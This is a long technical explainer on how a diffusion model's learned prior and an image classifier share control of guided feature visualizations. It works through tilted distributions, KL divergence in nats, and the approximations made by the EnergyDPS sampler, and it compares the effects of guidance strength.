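# Prior dominance in diffusion-guided feature visualization of large image classifiers

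## What is a diffusion-guided visualization, and what would it mean for the prior to dominate?

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of an image into a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "bell pepper", "fiddler crab" or "viaduct". The network computes many layers of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the scores. Training determines how it computes them, and nobody decides beforehand what each one should represent. Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what these numbers represent. A researcher picks one of them, produces an image that makes it large, and looks at the image.

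In a diffusion-guided visualization, a classifier steers a diffusion model, an image generator already trained on a large collection of pictures, as it produces an image. The results tend to look like photographs, so people find them easy to read. But the generator can make convincing photographs without the classifier's signal. The distribution of images it has learned is called the prior, written p(x). Under this distribution, a beach is likely and a field of coloured static is very unlikely. Prior dominance occurs when the generator, more than the classifier, determines what a viewer reads from the picture.

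### The search for a strongly activating image

A unit is whatever a researcher chooses to visualize, and its activation, s(x), is the number it outputs for an image x. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the usual candidates: a neuron at one position in the image, a channel (the same detector applied at every position), or the score for a class. It also describes a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and concludes that single neurons may be the wrong thing to look at. One later answer is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each direction serves as a unit in place of a neuron. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes its units from a variant of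 the SAE called a transcoder.

The simplest way to study a unit without synthesizing images is to run a large dataset through the network and keep the images that activate the unit most, called its natural exemplars. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, describes using the top nine images as common practice and explains its limits. The dataset may lack the image that would reveal what the unit does. The top nine may all show one kind of thing when the unit responds to several. And if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates the unit, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Olah and colleagues note that a dataset can also illustrate weak and middling activations, whereas a synthesized image generally shows one extreme.

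Activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009, builds the image instead of looking for it. The goal is x* = argmax s(x), the image with the highest activation among all possible images. The search starts from random pixels. It computes the gradient of s(x), which gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the activation and by how much. It then moves all the pixels a little way along the gradient and repeats:

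x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂s(x_t)/∂x_t

Here ε is a step size that the researcher sets by trial and error. The procedure resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Without further constraints, this search usually reaches a high activation and yields a picture that nobody can interpret. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. CaffeNet labelled the resulting image a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. An input to CaffeNet has 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, so the search can set about 155,000 numbers, and photographs make up a tiny fraction of the possible images. Training on photographs gives a network no particular reason to behave sensibly on other images. Olah and colleagues offer a more mechanical, partial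 explanation, that layers which skip over or pool neighbouring pixels put high-frequency patterns into the gradient. The noise is still evidence about the network, since it activates the unit.

### From hand-made penalties to learned generators

The remedies all push the search towards images that look more like photographs. The early ones subtract a hand-designed penalty R(x) from the activation and maximize s(x) − R(x). An L2 penalty grows with extreme pixel values, and a total-variation penalty grows when neighbouring pixels differ. Other methods blur the image slightly at each step, or shift and rotate it, so that only patterns robust to such changes can build up.

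These measures clean up the texture but don't change the composition. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a "bell pepper" image made with them may contain several pieces of pepper scattered across the frame and no whole pepper. They ask whether the network learned the shape of a pepper or only local cues such as its shiny green skin. A generator that always draws whole peppers would remove the scattered pieces without answering that question.

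Hand-made penalties are still used. *SALVE* (2025), which edits networks through SAE features, visualizes those features using the L2 and total-variation penalties. But methods without a learned generator often work poorly on large modern classifiers. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) shows two of them producing repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on ResNet50 and a large vision transformer, both ImageNet classifiers. *VITAL* also uses no generator, and instead adjusts the image until its activations inside the network follow the same distribution as those from real reference photographs.

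In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues trained a generator network to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into an image resembling an ImageNet photograph, then ran activation maximization on the code instead of the pixels. Changing the code alters the picture coherently, instead of changing each pixel separately, and the search can only reach images that the generator can produce. The results had natural colours and whole objects but little variety, and they looked much like the unit's natural exemplars. A 2017 successor, Plug and Play Generative Networks, made the images more diverse by adding a learned prior over the codes and a little random noise at every step.

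The 2017 work also supplied a common formula for these methods. Each step of the search adds three terms to the image:

- ε₁ times the gradient that raises the chosen unit above the others in its layer
- ε₂ times the gradient of log p(x), which moves the image towards something more likely under the prior
- random noise of size ε₃

Unconstrained search sets the weights to (1, 0, 0), which Nguyen and colleagues point out is the same as using a prior under which all images are equally likely. An L2 penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on the average image. Every method therefore uses a prior, so there is no prior-free visualization to compare against. Between 2009 and 2017, priors changed in how much they excluded and in whether people designed them or models learned them.

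### How a diffusion model generates, and how a unit steers it

Diffusion models are the next step in that history. Training one starts from real images. Take an image x₀ and mix it with random noise in a known proportion:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is pure noise, and α_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step number t rises, so almost nothing of the image is left at the last step, T. A network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise by minimizing the squared error between its prediction ε̂ and ε.

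Generation runs the other way. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, lay out a deterministic version of it. Start from pure noise x_T. Let the network predict the noise, and rearrange the formula above to get an estimate of the finished image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

The sampler then mixes the predicted noise back in, in a slightly smaller proportion, to get x_{t−1}, and repeats. Twenty or more of these steps give a good picture. The early estimates are vague, and the later ones fill in detail. In this version, all the randomness comes from the starting noise, the seed, which fixes much of the picture's layout before any detail exists. Some generators, including the widely used Stable Diffusion, run the whole process in a compressed representation and decode it into pixels at the end.

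The estimate x̂₀ is where a unit can enter. At every step Zhou and colleagues feed x̂₀ to the network under study, read off the activation s(x̂₀), and work out how a small change in the current noisy image would raise it. They then add that gradient to the step that the generator would have taken anyway:

x_{t−1} = x′_{t−1} + ζ_t · β · ∇s(x̂₀)

In this update, x′_{t−1} is the generator's own step, ζ_t is a step size, and β is the guidance strength, which weights the unit's signal. Using x̂₀ makes sense because the network under study learned from clean images, and a partly noised one would fall outside its training data. When β is zero, the procedure returns an ordinary, unguided sample from the generator. For larger β, it aims at what Zhou and colleagues call a tilted distribution, the prior reweighted towards images with high activation. They tested the method on DINOv3, a network trained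 without labels, so their results do not automatically carry over to classifiers. The procedure requires only an activation with a gradient, however, which a classifier's units also have.

Many generators also accept text prompts. In Stable Diffusion, an encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors, which the noise-predicting network receives at every step. In a method called classifier-free guidance, the generator strengthens the prompt's influence by predicting the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerating the difference: ε̂ = ε_prompt + w · (ε_prompt − ε_empty). The weight w controls only the influence of the text, so it is separate from β and unrelated to the classifier under study.

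A text-conditioned generator can also be steered by using the unit's gradient to change the generator's input. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) optimize the prompt vectors until the generated images strongly activate a classifier's unit. They rely on the generator for realism, so their objective has no penalty for unrealistic images. *DEXTER* (2025) likewise drives a frozen Stable Diffusion with an optimized text prompt. Augustin and colleagues optimize the starting noise as well as the text vectors at each denoising step, backpropagating through the entire chain. To visualize a neuron, they maximize only its activation, with no β. The restriction to images that Stable Diffusion can generate replaces R(x).

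### Four things that dominance can mean

When a learned generator supplies the realism in a visualization, it is unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. Görgün and colleagues make this point about two older types of generator, generative adversarial networks and autoencoders, but it applies at least as well to diffusion models, which are also learned priors. Olah and colleagues said much the same in 2017, and added that a search under a strong enough learned prior comes to resemble a search through the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues warned in 2019 that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading pictures, but their own tests had shown their generator to be more flexible than they expected. It could draw blurry and cut-up images, and when they visualized a classifier trained on pictures with swapped colour channels, the visualizations came out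 in the swapped colours.

Every method has some prior, so showing that the generator contributed does not establish that the prior dominates. "Dominance" can refer to four situations, which call for different checks. An invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose one channel of an ImageNet classifier responds to the grainy texture of sand and little else, and its best natural exemplars reach an activation of about 15. Augustin and colleagues visualized a similar real neuron, which an ImageNet classifier uses for the class "fiddler crab". Raising its activation strengthened the sandy background of a crab photograph, and lowering it removed the sand.

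In the mildest case, the prior fills in details to which the unit does not respond. For example, a visualization with an activation of 15 might show a beach at sunset, with surf and a palm tree, when the activation comes entirely from the sand. The sea and the palm tree appear because pictures of sand in the generator's training data often contain them. A viewer who labels the unit "beach scenes" mistakes these additions for something the unit detects. Guidance has still produced an image that activates the unit, and the error is in the interpretation. Natural exemplars can lead to the same error, as with the bird on its branch. The error is easier to spot with several images of the same unit, if some show a desert or a sandpit.

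The prior can also keep the activation low. Suppose the guidance is weak and the seed happens to lead towards a city street. The finished picture is a plausible street with slightly yellowish paving, and the unit outputs 3 when the researcher feeds the picture back to the classifier. This failure is easy to detect if the researcher measures and reports the achieved activation. Increasing β is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks.

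Even when guided images reach a high activation, the prior can hide features that the generator rarely or never draws. If the sand channel responded even more strongly to a regular speckle that occurs in no photograph, every guided image would still show sand and score about 15, and the speckle would never turn up. Unconstrained search might find it. The omission matters little to someone who wants to know how the classifier treats ordinary photographs, but someone looking for inputs that could fool it would miss the main finding. Zhou and colleagues concede that their own method has this limit, since a prior over natural images can favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural evidence that matters to the model. Researchers disagree about which generators hide the most. Pennisi and colleagues object that the 2016 generator could only draw from its own training distribution, which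 hinders the discovery of new biases, and they expect optimized prompts to produce a wider range of images. Zhou and colleagues reply that prompts are also a bottleneck, because many features have no good description in words.

Finally, the starting prompt or the seed can supply the concept before guidance begins. Suppose a researcher notices that the channel's natural exemplars were taken at the seaside and starts the generator from "a photograph of a beach". The resulting picture shows a beach, and the activation is 12 before guidance and 15 after it. The picture agrees with the exemplars mostly because the researcher based the prompt on them. Real methods come close to this. To visualize a neuron, Augustin and colleagues have another model list the objects in the training images that activate it most, generate pictures of each object, and begin the optimization from the prompt whose pictures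 score highest. The search needs a sensible starting point, but choosing it this way makes the agreement between the result and the natural exemplars weaker evidence than it looks.

In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided image generation with both a DINOv3 feature and a score for how well the image matched a fixed caption. Across four images, the caption score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The caption was an active guidance signal and not just a starting point, so a starting prompt alone may well have a smaller effect.

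The seed affects an image's layout more than its subject. If the starting noise leads to a picture with a pale band across the bottom, the sand will fill that band below a horizon, and a viewer may think the horizon is part of the feature. Pennisi and colleagues draw fresh noise at every optimization step because a prompt tuned to a single seed overfits to it. Generating the final images from many seeds also helps show which parts come from the seed, since the horizon will move between images while the sand remains. Varying the seed does not remove the influence of a prompt that says "beach" every time.

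## How do the prior and the classifier share control of the image?

A guided picture of a beach is weak evidence about a unit if the generator draws beaches half the time without guidance, but much stronger evidence if it draws one only once in ten thousand images. The classifier's contribution is therefore the difference between the distribution of images that the generator makes alone, p(x), and the distribution that it makes under guidance, q(x). Zhou and colleagues start from this comparison and derive exactly what the prior and the classifier each determine when the sampler is ideal.

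### The closest distribution that still activates the unit

They measure the difference with the KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = the average, over images x drawn from q, of log( q(x) / p(x) )

The KL divergence of q from the prior p is zero when the two agree everywhere, and infinite when q contains images that the generator never produces. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If we keep only the generator's images that belong to some set, and that set makes up a fraction P of its output, the resulting distribution has a divergence of log(1/P) nats from the prior. This is 6.9 nats if we keep one image in a thousand, and 13.8 if we keep one in a million.

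Zhou and colleagues want two things from a set of visualizations. The images should activate the unit, so the mean activation under q has to reach some level m. People should also be able to read the images, and here closeness to natural images serves as a stand-in, so KL(q‖p) should be as small as possible. The best compromise is the tilted distribution:

q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(β·s(x)) / Z(β)

Z(β) is the average of exp(β·s(x)) over the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any distribution q, split log(q/p) into log(q/q_β) + log(q_β/p), and then average over q:

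KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β·E_q[s] − log Z(β)

Here E_q[s] is the mean activation under q. When β is set so that q_β has a mean activation of exactly m, any distribution q with a mean activation of at least m has a middle term of at least β·m. Its first term can't be negative, so q lies at least β·m − log Z(β) nats from the prior. The tilted distribution q_β lies exactly that far away, and every other distribution that reaches m lies farther. If the prior's mean activation is m or more, β is zero and the prior is the answer. If m is higher than the activation of any image the generator can produce, there is no solution.

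By the same equation, a method that reaches the same mean with another distribution q is KL(q‖q_β) nats further from the prior than q_β is. Zhou and colleagues apply this to prompt-based methods, which can only choose among the distributions that prompts can produce. They ran *DEXTER*, which is limited to prompts made of real words, on one DINOv3 feature. Its best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

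The ratio q_β(x)/p(x) depends on the image only through its activation, so two images with the same activation keep the relative odds that the generator gave them. In the invented sand channel example, the proportion of images with a palm tree is the same among guided images with an activation of 15 as among the generator's own images with that activation. The classifier determines which images belong to each activation level, β changes how often each level occurs, and the generator determines how images vary within a level.

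Guidance still makes palm trees more common, because they often appear with sand, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that the unit detects them. A perfect sampler would also produce these extra palm trees, so better sampling can't fix this form of prior dominance.

### Counting the classifier's contribution in nats

Write m(β) for the mean activation under q_β. Differentiating log Z(β) gives m(β), and differentiating again gives the rate at which m(β) rises:

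d/dβ log Z(β) = E_p[s·exp(β·s)] / Z(β) = m(β)

m′(β) = E_{q_β}[s²] − m(β)² = the variance of s under q_β

With an exact sampler, the mean activation rises with the guidance strength β at a rate equal to the variance of the activation across images sampled at that β. A variance is never negative, so stronger guidance never lowers the mean. The mean climbs quickly while the images still differ a lot in activation, and levels off once they all have about the same activation.

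The distance from the prior follows. The derivation above gave KL(q_β‖p) = β·m(β) − log Z(β). Because Z(0) = 1, log Z(β) equals the area under the curve of m from 0 to β, and so:

KL(q_β‖p) = β·m(β) − ∫₀^β m(u) du

On a plot of mean activation against β, the KL divergence of the guided distribution from the prior is the area of the rectangle of width β and height m(β), minus the area under the curve from 0 to β. Raising the mean activation by a further small amount δ adds β·δ nats to this divergence, so early gains in activation add less divergence than later gains of the same size.

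This makes the classifier's contribution measurable in principle. A researcher can generate a few hundred images at each of a dozen guidance strengths, run them through the classifier, average the activations, and add up the areas. The calculation never evaluates p(x), which is useful because a diffusion model supplies samples but not their probabilities, as Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) point out in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* Zhou and colleagues prove the relations behind the formula but use them to find the β that produces a desired activation.

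The number of nats that guidance contributes also limits how much it can visibly change the images. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives two standard results. Reducing each image to a property, such as whether it contains a palm tree, can't increase the KL divergence between two sets of images. And the frequency of any property can differ between the sets by at most √(KL/2). If guidance contributed only 0.1 nats, no visible property became more or less common by more than about 22 percentage points, so the guided images are mostly what the generator would have made anyway. Above 2 nats, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and rules nothing out. The number of nats also limits how well a viewer can tell one unit's images from another's.

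These numbers are tiny compared with the information in a whole picture. A 256 × 256 photograph stored as a JPEG takes up roughly 100,000 bits, while 13.8 nats is about 20 bits. By this rough comparison, the generator supplies nearly all of the information in any guided image, however faithful the method. A few bits can still determine the subject, since picking one of ImageNet's thousand classes takes about ten.

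### Two cases that can be worked out by hand

Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian over the 155,000 pixel values of an image, and the activation is linear, s(x) = w·x, where w is a unit vector. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(β·w·x) and completing the square gives the same Gaussian, shifted by β along w. The mean activation is then β, its variance stays at 1, and the formula gives β² − β²/2 = β²/2 nats.

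At β = 5, the guided distribution has a KL divergence of 12.5 nats from the prior. An unguided image reaches an activation of 5 only about three times in ten million, so guidance has a large effect on the unit's activation. Yet a typical image from this prior lies about 393 units from the centre, and guidance moves it by only 5, in one direction. In every other direction the image is still a plain draw from the prior. Discarding all unguided images with activations below about 4.8, as dataset search does, also gives a mean of 5, but the divergence is then 14.1 nats. It is 1.6 nats higher because the tilted distribution has the smallest divergence for a given mean.

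Real features are often closer to binary. Let s be 1 if an image contains a given feature and 0 if not, and suppose one in a million images from the prior contains the feature. Then Z(β) is very nearly 1 + 10⁻⁶·e^β, and the share of guided images with the feature is 10⁻⁶·e^β / Z(β).

| β | Guided images with the feature | Distance from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
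| 13.8 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 18 | 98.5% | 13.5 |

As β increases, guidance has almost no effect at first, and then the feature comes to appear in most images within a few units of β. The halfway point is at β = log(1,000,000) = 13.8. The distance from the prior can never exceed 13.8, because at very large β guidance only restricts the generator to the one in a million images that have the feature. A feature found in one in a billion images needs a β of 20.7 to reach the halfway point, and no β will produce a feature that the generator never generates.

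At β = 10, 98 of every 100 images are irrelevant, so someone who stopped there might conclude that the unit has no clear meaning, when the guidance was just too weak. The steep rise also makes a coarse sweep unreliable. At β = 20 the true figure is 13.8 nats, but measuring at β = 0, 10 and 20 and joining the points with straight lines gives 14.8, and measuring only at 0 and 20 gives 10.0.

The threshold also depends on the scale of s. If the feature produced an activation of 15 instead of 1, a β of 0.92 would reach the halfway point, and the number of nats needed would be the same. Nats can therefore be compared between units of a network, but guidance strengths can't.

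### EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues call their sampler EnergyDPS, after diffusion posterior sampling (DPS). Chung, Kim and colleagues published DPS in 2023 as a method for reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, such as blurred photographs. It nudges the generator towards images that agree with the measurement. EnergyDPS instead nudges the generator towards images that raise a unit's activation, s(x̂₀). At every step it adds the gradient of s(x̂₀), weighted by β and the step size ζ_t, to the generator's own update. To find how each pixel of x_t affects the activation, it backpropagates through both the network under study and the generator.

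At every step, the generator's own update blends x_t and x̂₀ in proportions set by the noise schedule and adds a little fresh noise. The starting noise alone therefore does not determine the layout, unlike in a deterministic sampler. Visualizing another unit requires no training.

The network under study was a DINOv3 model that the paper calls "ResNeXt Large", almost certainly by mistake. The convolutional models in *DINOv3* (2025) are ConvNeXts, a different architecture, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) lists only vision transformers and ConvNeXts among the family's smaller members. The activations that Zhou and colleagues extracted have 768 channels on a 16 × 16 grid, which fits the third stage of ConvNeXt-Large, a network with 198 million parameters. It learned to imitate a much larger DINOv3 model trained on 1.7 billion images, and it has no class outputs.

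The units came from a transcoder trained on the activations of a million ImageNet images at layer 20 of that stage, with at most 64 features active at any position. Each feature has one activation per grid position, but the sampler needs a single number, so Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 times the maximum over the grid plus 0.7 times the average of the positive values. Guiding on the maximum alone was less stable and tended to produce repetitive textures. The weighting is part of the method, not a property of the network, and it favours images that show the feature in many places. The generator was a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, without text prompts. The sampler left out the guidance term in any step where the activation already exceeded a chosen value.

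### The toy experiments

Nobody can compute the true tilted distribution for photographs, so Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on points in a plane. Their prior is a mixture of four equal round clusters, one in each quadrant. The activation depends only on a point's direction from the centre. It is 0 towards the upper right, 4 towards the upper left and lower right, and 8 towards the lower left. The mean activation under the prior is 4, and in the experiments they raise it to 5, 6 and 7.

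One experiment compared the tilted distribution with a hard threshold that discards every point below a cutoff, after tuning both to the same mean activation. The experiment was two-dimensional, so it could sample the tilted distribution by reweighting points drawn from the prior, without a diffusion model. The table gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the frequency of any property, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show how far each distribution shifts when the target mean rises by 0.08.

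| Target mean | Threshold: distance from prior | Tilted: distance from prior | Threshold: shift | Tilted: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The tilted distribution stays closer to the prior at every level and is less sensitive to the exact target. The theory guarantees that it is closer in KL, but not in the distance used here. The threshold also leaves more points barely above the cutoff. At a mean of 7, 1.9% of its points lie within 0.05 of the cutoff, compared with 0.8% for the tilted distribution. Similarly, a slightly different cutoff replaces some of the top images in a dataset search.

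A rough calculation shows that the classifier has to shift the distribution only slightly in the toy problem. If each cluster is treated as a single point, the prior puts a quarter of its weight at activation 0, half at 4 and a quarter at 8. The tilted distributions then have total variation distances from the prior of 0.14, 0.31 and 0.52, close to the measured values, and KL divergences from it of about 0.06, 0.26 and 0.63 nats. A quarter of the prior's weight is already in the best-scoring cluster, whereas a feature in a large network may appear in one image in thousands.

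The other toy experiment compared three ways of producing samples at matched activation. For retrieval, Zhou and colleagues drew a finite pool of points from the prior and kept the k with the highest activation, choosing k to match the target mean activation. For regularized optimization, they started from many random points and tried to maximize activation minus a penalty. For EnergyDPS, they used the exact formula for the noisy prior instead of a trained generator. They smoothed each set of samples in the same way and estimated its KL divergence from the prior. EnergyDPS was closest to the prior at all three activation levels, the retrieved points clustered near the cutoff, and regularized optimization produced samples far from the prior.

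The comparison favors EnergyDPS. Top-k retrieval is a hard threshold, which in theory must do worse than the tilted distribution. The penalty in the regularized search rewards points higher in the plane, although the highest activations are at the lower left, so that result mostly shows the harm done by a badly chosen prior. The experiment shows that an approximate sampler can keep the advantage of the tilted distribution in two dimensions with a perfect generator, but not that the sampler is exact. The calibration adjusted the guidance strength until the mean activation was right, so the comparison at matched activation would look the same whether or not a given β produces the m(β) that the formula predicts.

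### Why scoring the predicted clean image is only an approximation

Zhou and colleagues call EnergyDPS a faithful sampler of the tilted distribution, but their proof covers only an idealized version. They acknowledge in an appendix that the practical version gives up exactness to be more general.

An exact sampler has to add a particular gradient at every step, which *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) writes out for the same kind of target:

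∇ log E[ exp(β·s(x₀)) | x_t ]

A half-noised image x_t could turn into many finished images x₀, and the expectation runs over all of them, weighted by how likely the generator is to produce each. EnergyDPS instead uses β·∇s(x̂₀), where x̂₀ is the average of those possible images. The sampler therefore scores one average image when it should average the scores of many.

x̂₀ is an average of possible images, and such an average is often not a valid image. If a noisy picture could become either a desert or a snowfield, x̂₀ is a pale blur, and the unit's response to it may have little to do with its response to either scene. *Consistency Model is an Effective Posterior Sample Approximation for Diffusion Inverse Solvers* (2024) shows that a segmentation network, which labels the regions of an image, gave nonsensical output when applied to the average image. Feeding x̂₀ to the classifier avoids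 showing it raw noise, but in the early steps x̂₀ also lies outside the classifier's training data.

Averaging also hides rare outcomes. The exact term depends heavily on the few finished images with a high activation, because exp(β·s) is very large for them, but these images barely show in the average. This discrepancy is called Jensen's gap, the difference between the average of a curved function and the function of the average. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the approximation becomes accurate when the possible finished images are nearly identical. This happens late in the process, once the subject and layout are settled.

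In the Gaussian example, the two gradients are identical at every step because the activation is linear, so EnergyDPS would be exact with the right step sizes. The gradients differ greatly for the one-in-a-million feature. Let P be the probability that the current noisy image ends up with the feature, and assume, in EnergyDPS's favor, that the network gives the blurred average a score of exactly P. With β = 13.8, EnergyDPS always pushes with 13.8 times the gradient of P. At the start, when P is one in a million, the exact push is about 500,000 times the gradient of P, or some 36,000 times stronger than EnergyDPS's. Near the end, when P is close to 1, the exact push is about equal to the gradient of P, so EnergyDPS pushes too hard. Because its guidance is too weak while the subject is undecided, the choice of subject is left largely to the generator.

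Burns and Fridovich-Keil observed errors of this kind in the original DPS. They compared it with a reference sampler they built for image reconstruction, which approaches the correct answer as the training set grows. Depending on the step size ζ, DPS gave the measurement too much or too little weight at intermediate steps. Its results had the wrong spread, came from parts of the prior that contradicted the measurement, or fitted the measurement but not the prior. These errors appeared even with the simplest measurements when the prior had several separate clusters, as any prior over photographs does. The tests used reconstruction problems rather than classifier units, but EnergyDPS takes its step sizes from DPS.

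### What the approximation does to the nats estimate

β and ζ_t enter the update only as a product, so β has the meaning it has in the formula only if ζ_t equals the weight that the noise schedule gives to the generator's own gradient at that step. There is no reason to expect this of step sizes chosen for image reconstruction. If the true guidance is half as strong as the stated β, every small gain in activation is counted at twice its true number of nats, and the estimate is double the correct value. If the step sizes are too large, the estimate is too low. Weak early guidance also makes the estimate too high. Suppose the one-in-a-million feature reached 50% of the images at a β of 30 instead of 13.8. A sweep would then give about 14 nats, when the tilted distribution needs only 6.

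The sweep can also miss some changes entirely because it records only activations. If guidance adds an odd texture without changing the activation, the images move away from the prior but the estimate stays the same. By the derivation above, the tilted distribution is the closest to the prior for any given mean activation, so the actual samples are at least as far from the prior as an exact sampler's would be at the same mean.

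The cap is easier to handle, because turning off the guidance when the activation s exceeds c is the same as guiding with the smaller of s and c, which has its own tilted distribution. The formula still applies if the researcher averages the capped activation instead of the raw one.

One way to check the sampler without access to p(x) is to compare the slope of the mean activation at each β with the variance of the activations among the images at that β. The sweep provides both, and they are equal for an exact sampler. A mismatch shows that the estimate is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the odd texture would also pass this check.

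More accurate samplers exist, but each has drawbacks. One type, which *Interacting particle guidance for sampling reward-tilted generative priors* (2026) reviews, generates many images in parallel and corrects the bias by repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. According to *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (2026), random fluctuations from the repeated copying build up and can bias the final images. A second type estimates the exact expectation by finishing each noisy image many times. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) notes that such estimates are biased for any finite number of samples and can vary widely, because rare images with a high score dominate them, which makes rare features the hardest case. A third type trains an extra network to predict the exact term. Zhou and colleagues reject it because it would need a new network for every feature and every β.

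Nobody can yet apply the estimate to their real feature sweep. For one DINOv3 feature, they list the mean activation and the distance from unguided samples at three guidance strengths, but not the strengths themselves. A new sweep of 500 images at each of twelve strengths would take about 160 hours on one Nvidia H100, since EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on that chip.

A cruder lower bound on the KL divergence of the guided images from the prior doesn't need β and holds for any sampler. Suppose the sand channel's activation always lies between 0 and 20, and its mean is 0.02 over unguided samples and 15 over guided images. If we toss a coin for each image that lands heads with probability s(x)/20, it lands heads for 0.1% of unguided images and 75% of guided ones. Tossing a coin for each image can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the guided images and the prior is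 at least the divergence between the two coins, which is 4.6 nats. This bound requires a reliable estimate of the unguided mean, and a small sample could easily miss the few images that determine it.

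## What does stronger guidance gain and cost?

In the first large experiment on guidance strength, the classifier gave high scores to images in which people could not see the intended class. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a diffusion model on ImageNet without labels and steered it towards one class at a time. Their unit was the logarithm of the class probability, and their guidance scale has the role of β. They also trained a classifier on noisy images, so it could score the half-finished picture x_t directly, without the blurred prediction x̂₀.

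With an exact sampler and an accurate classifier, a scale of 1 would be enough to draw corgis. By Bayes' rule, the prior multiplied by the probability of "corgi" is proportional to the distribution of the generator's own corgi pictures. In practice, at scale 1 the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but the images did not show that class. At scale 10 the probability rose to nearly 100%, and most of the images showed corgis.

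An unguided image's average probability across ImageNet's thousand classes is 0.1%. By the same coin-tossing argument that bounds the sand channel's divergence, a rise from 0.1% to 50% means that the scale-1 images diverge from the prior by at least 2.8 nats. Guidance had changed them a good deal, but the change showed only in the classifier's score.

Dhariwal and Nichol scored sets of 256 × 256 images with several measures. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a generated set with real photographs using the features of a standard network, and a lower score is better. The Inception Score is high when a classifier assigns each image to one class with high confidence and the set covers many classes. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated set covers. The second generator in the table also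 receives the class label as input.

| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.2 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 10.9 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.6 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.1 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

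For the generator without labels, weak guidance was worse than none. Between scales 1 and 10, class probability and realism improved together, but variety decreased, with recall falling from 0.65 to 0.44. The generator with labels had its best FID at scale 1. Its precision kept rising up to scale 10, but by then its recall was about half the unguided value. A finer sweep at 128 × 128 pixels showed the same pattern above scale 1, with precision rising, recall falling, and FID lowest at an intermediate scale.

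Losing variety matters for visualization because viewers compare several pictures to work out which parts the unit responds to. If strong guidance makes the pictures alike, the same palm tree may appear in all of them, and comparing them won't show whether the unit responds to it.

These FID scores don't apply directly to guidance towards a single channel. Dhariwal and Nichol spread their guided images over all thousand classes, so the set could resemble ImageNet. Successful guidance towards one channel has to move the images away from photographs in general, and Zhou and colleagues found a larger distance from unguided samples at higher activations. FID can't separate this intended shift from damage to the images.

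### When the seed points elsewhere

Guiding towards a fixed target does more harm when the starting noise leads towards something else. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) reused Dhariwal and Nichol's generator and classifier on ImageNet. They compared images made with no guidance, with fixed guidance at a range of scales, and with their own method, which at every step guides towards whichever class the noisy image already resembles most. Their method scored higher than fixed guidance at the same scales, by 8 points in precision and 5 in Inception Score in the best setting.

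They attribute the gap to overshooting. When the label doesn't fit the starting noise, guidance makes large corrections, and the errors grow with the size of the correction. They also trained a generator on pictures that each contain only one kind of shape, and counted how often it mixed shapes in one picture. Fixed guidance reduced these faults by 11% and the adaptive method by 74%. On a second set of shapes, fixed guidance made the faults slightly more common.

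Feature visualization can't use this remedy because its target has to stay fixed. If each image could drift to the class it already resembles, the prior would determine the subject. A researcher can run many seeds, though, and a strained picture from one seed may only mean that the seed was a poor match for the unit.

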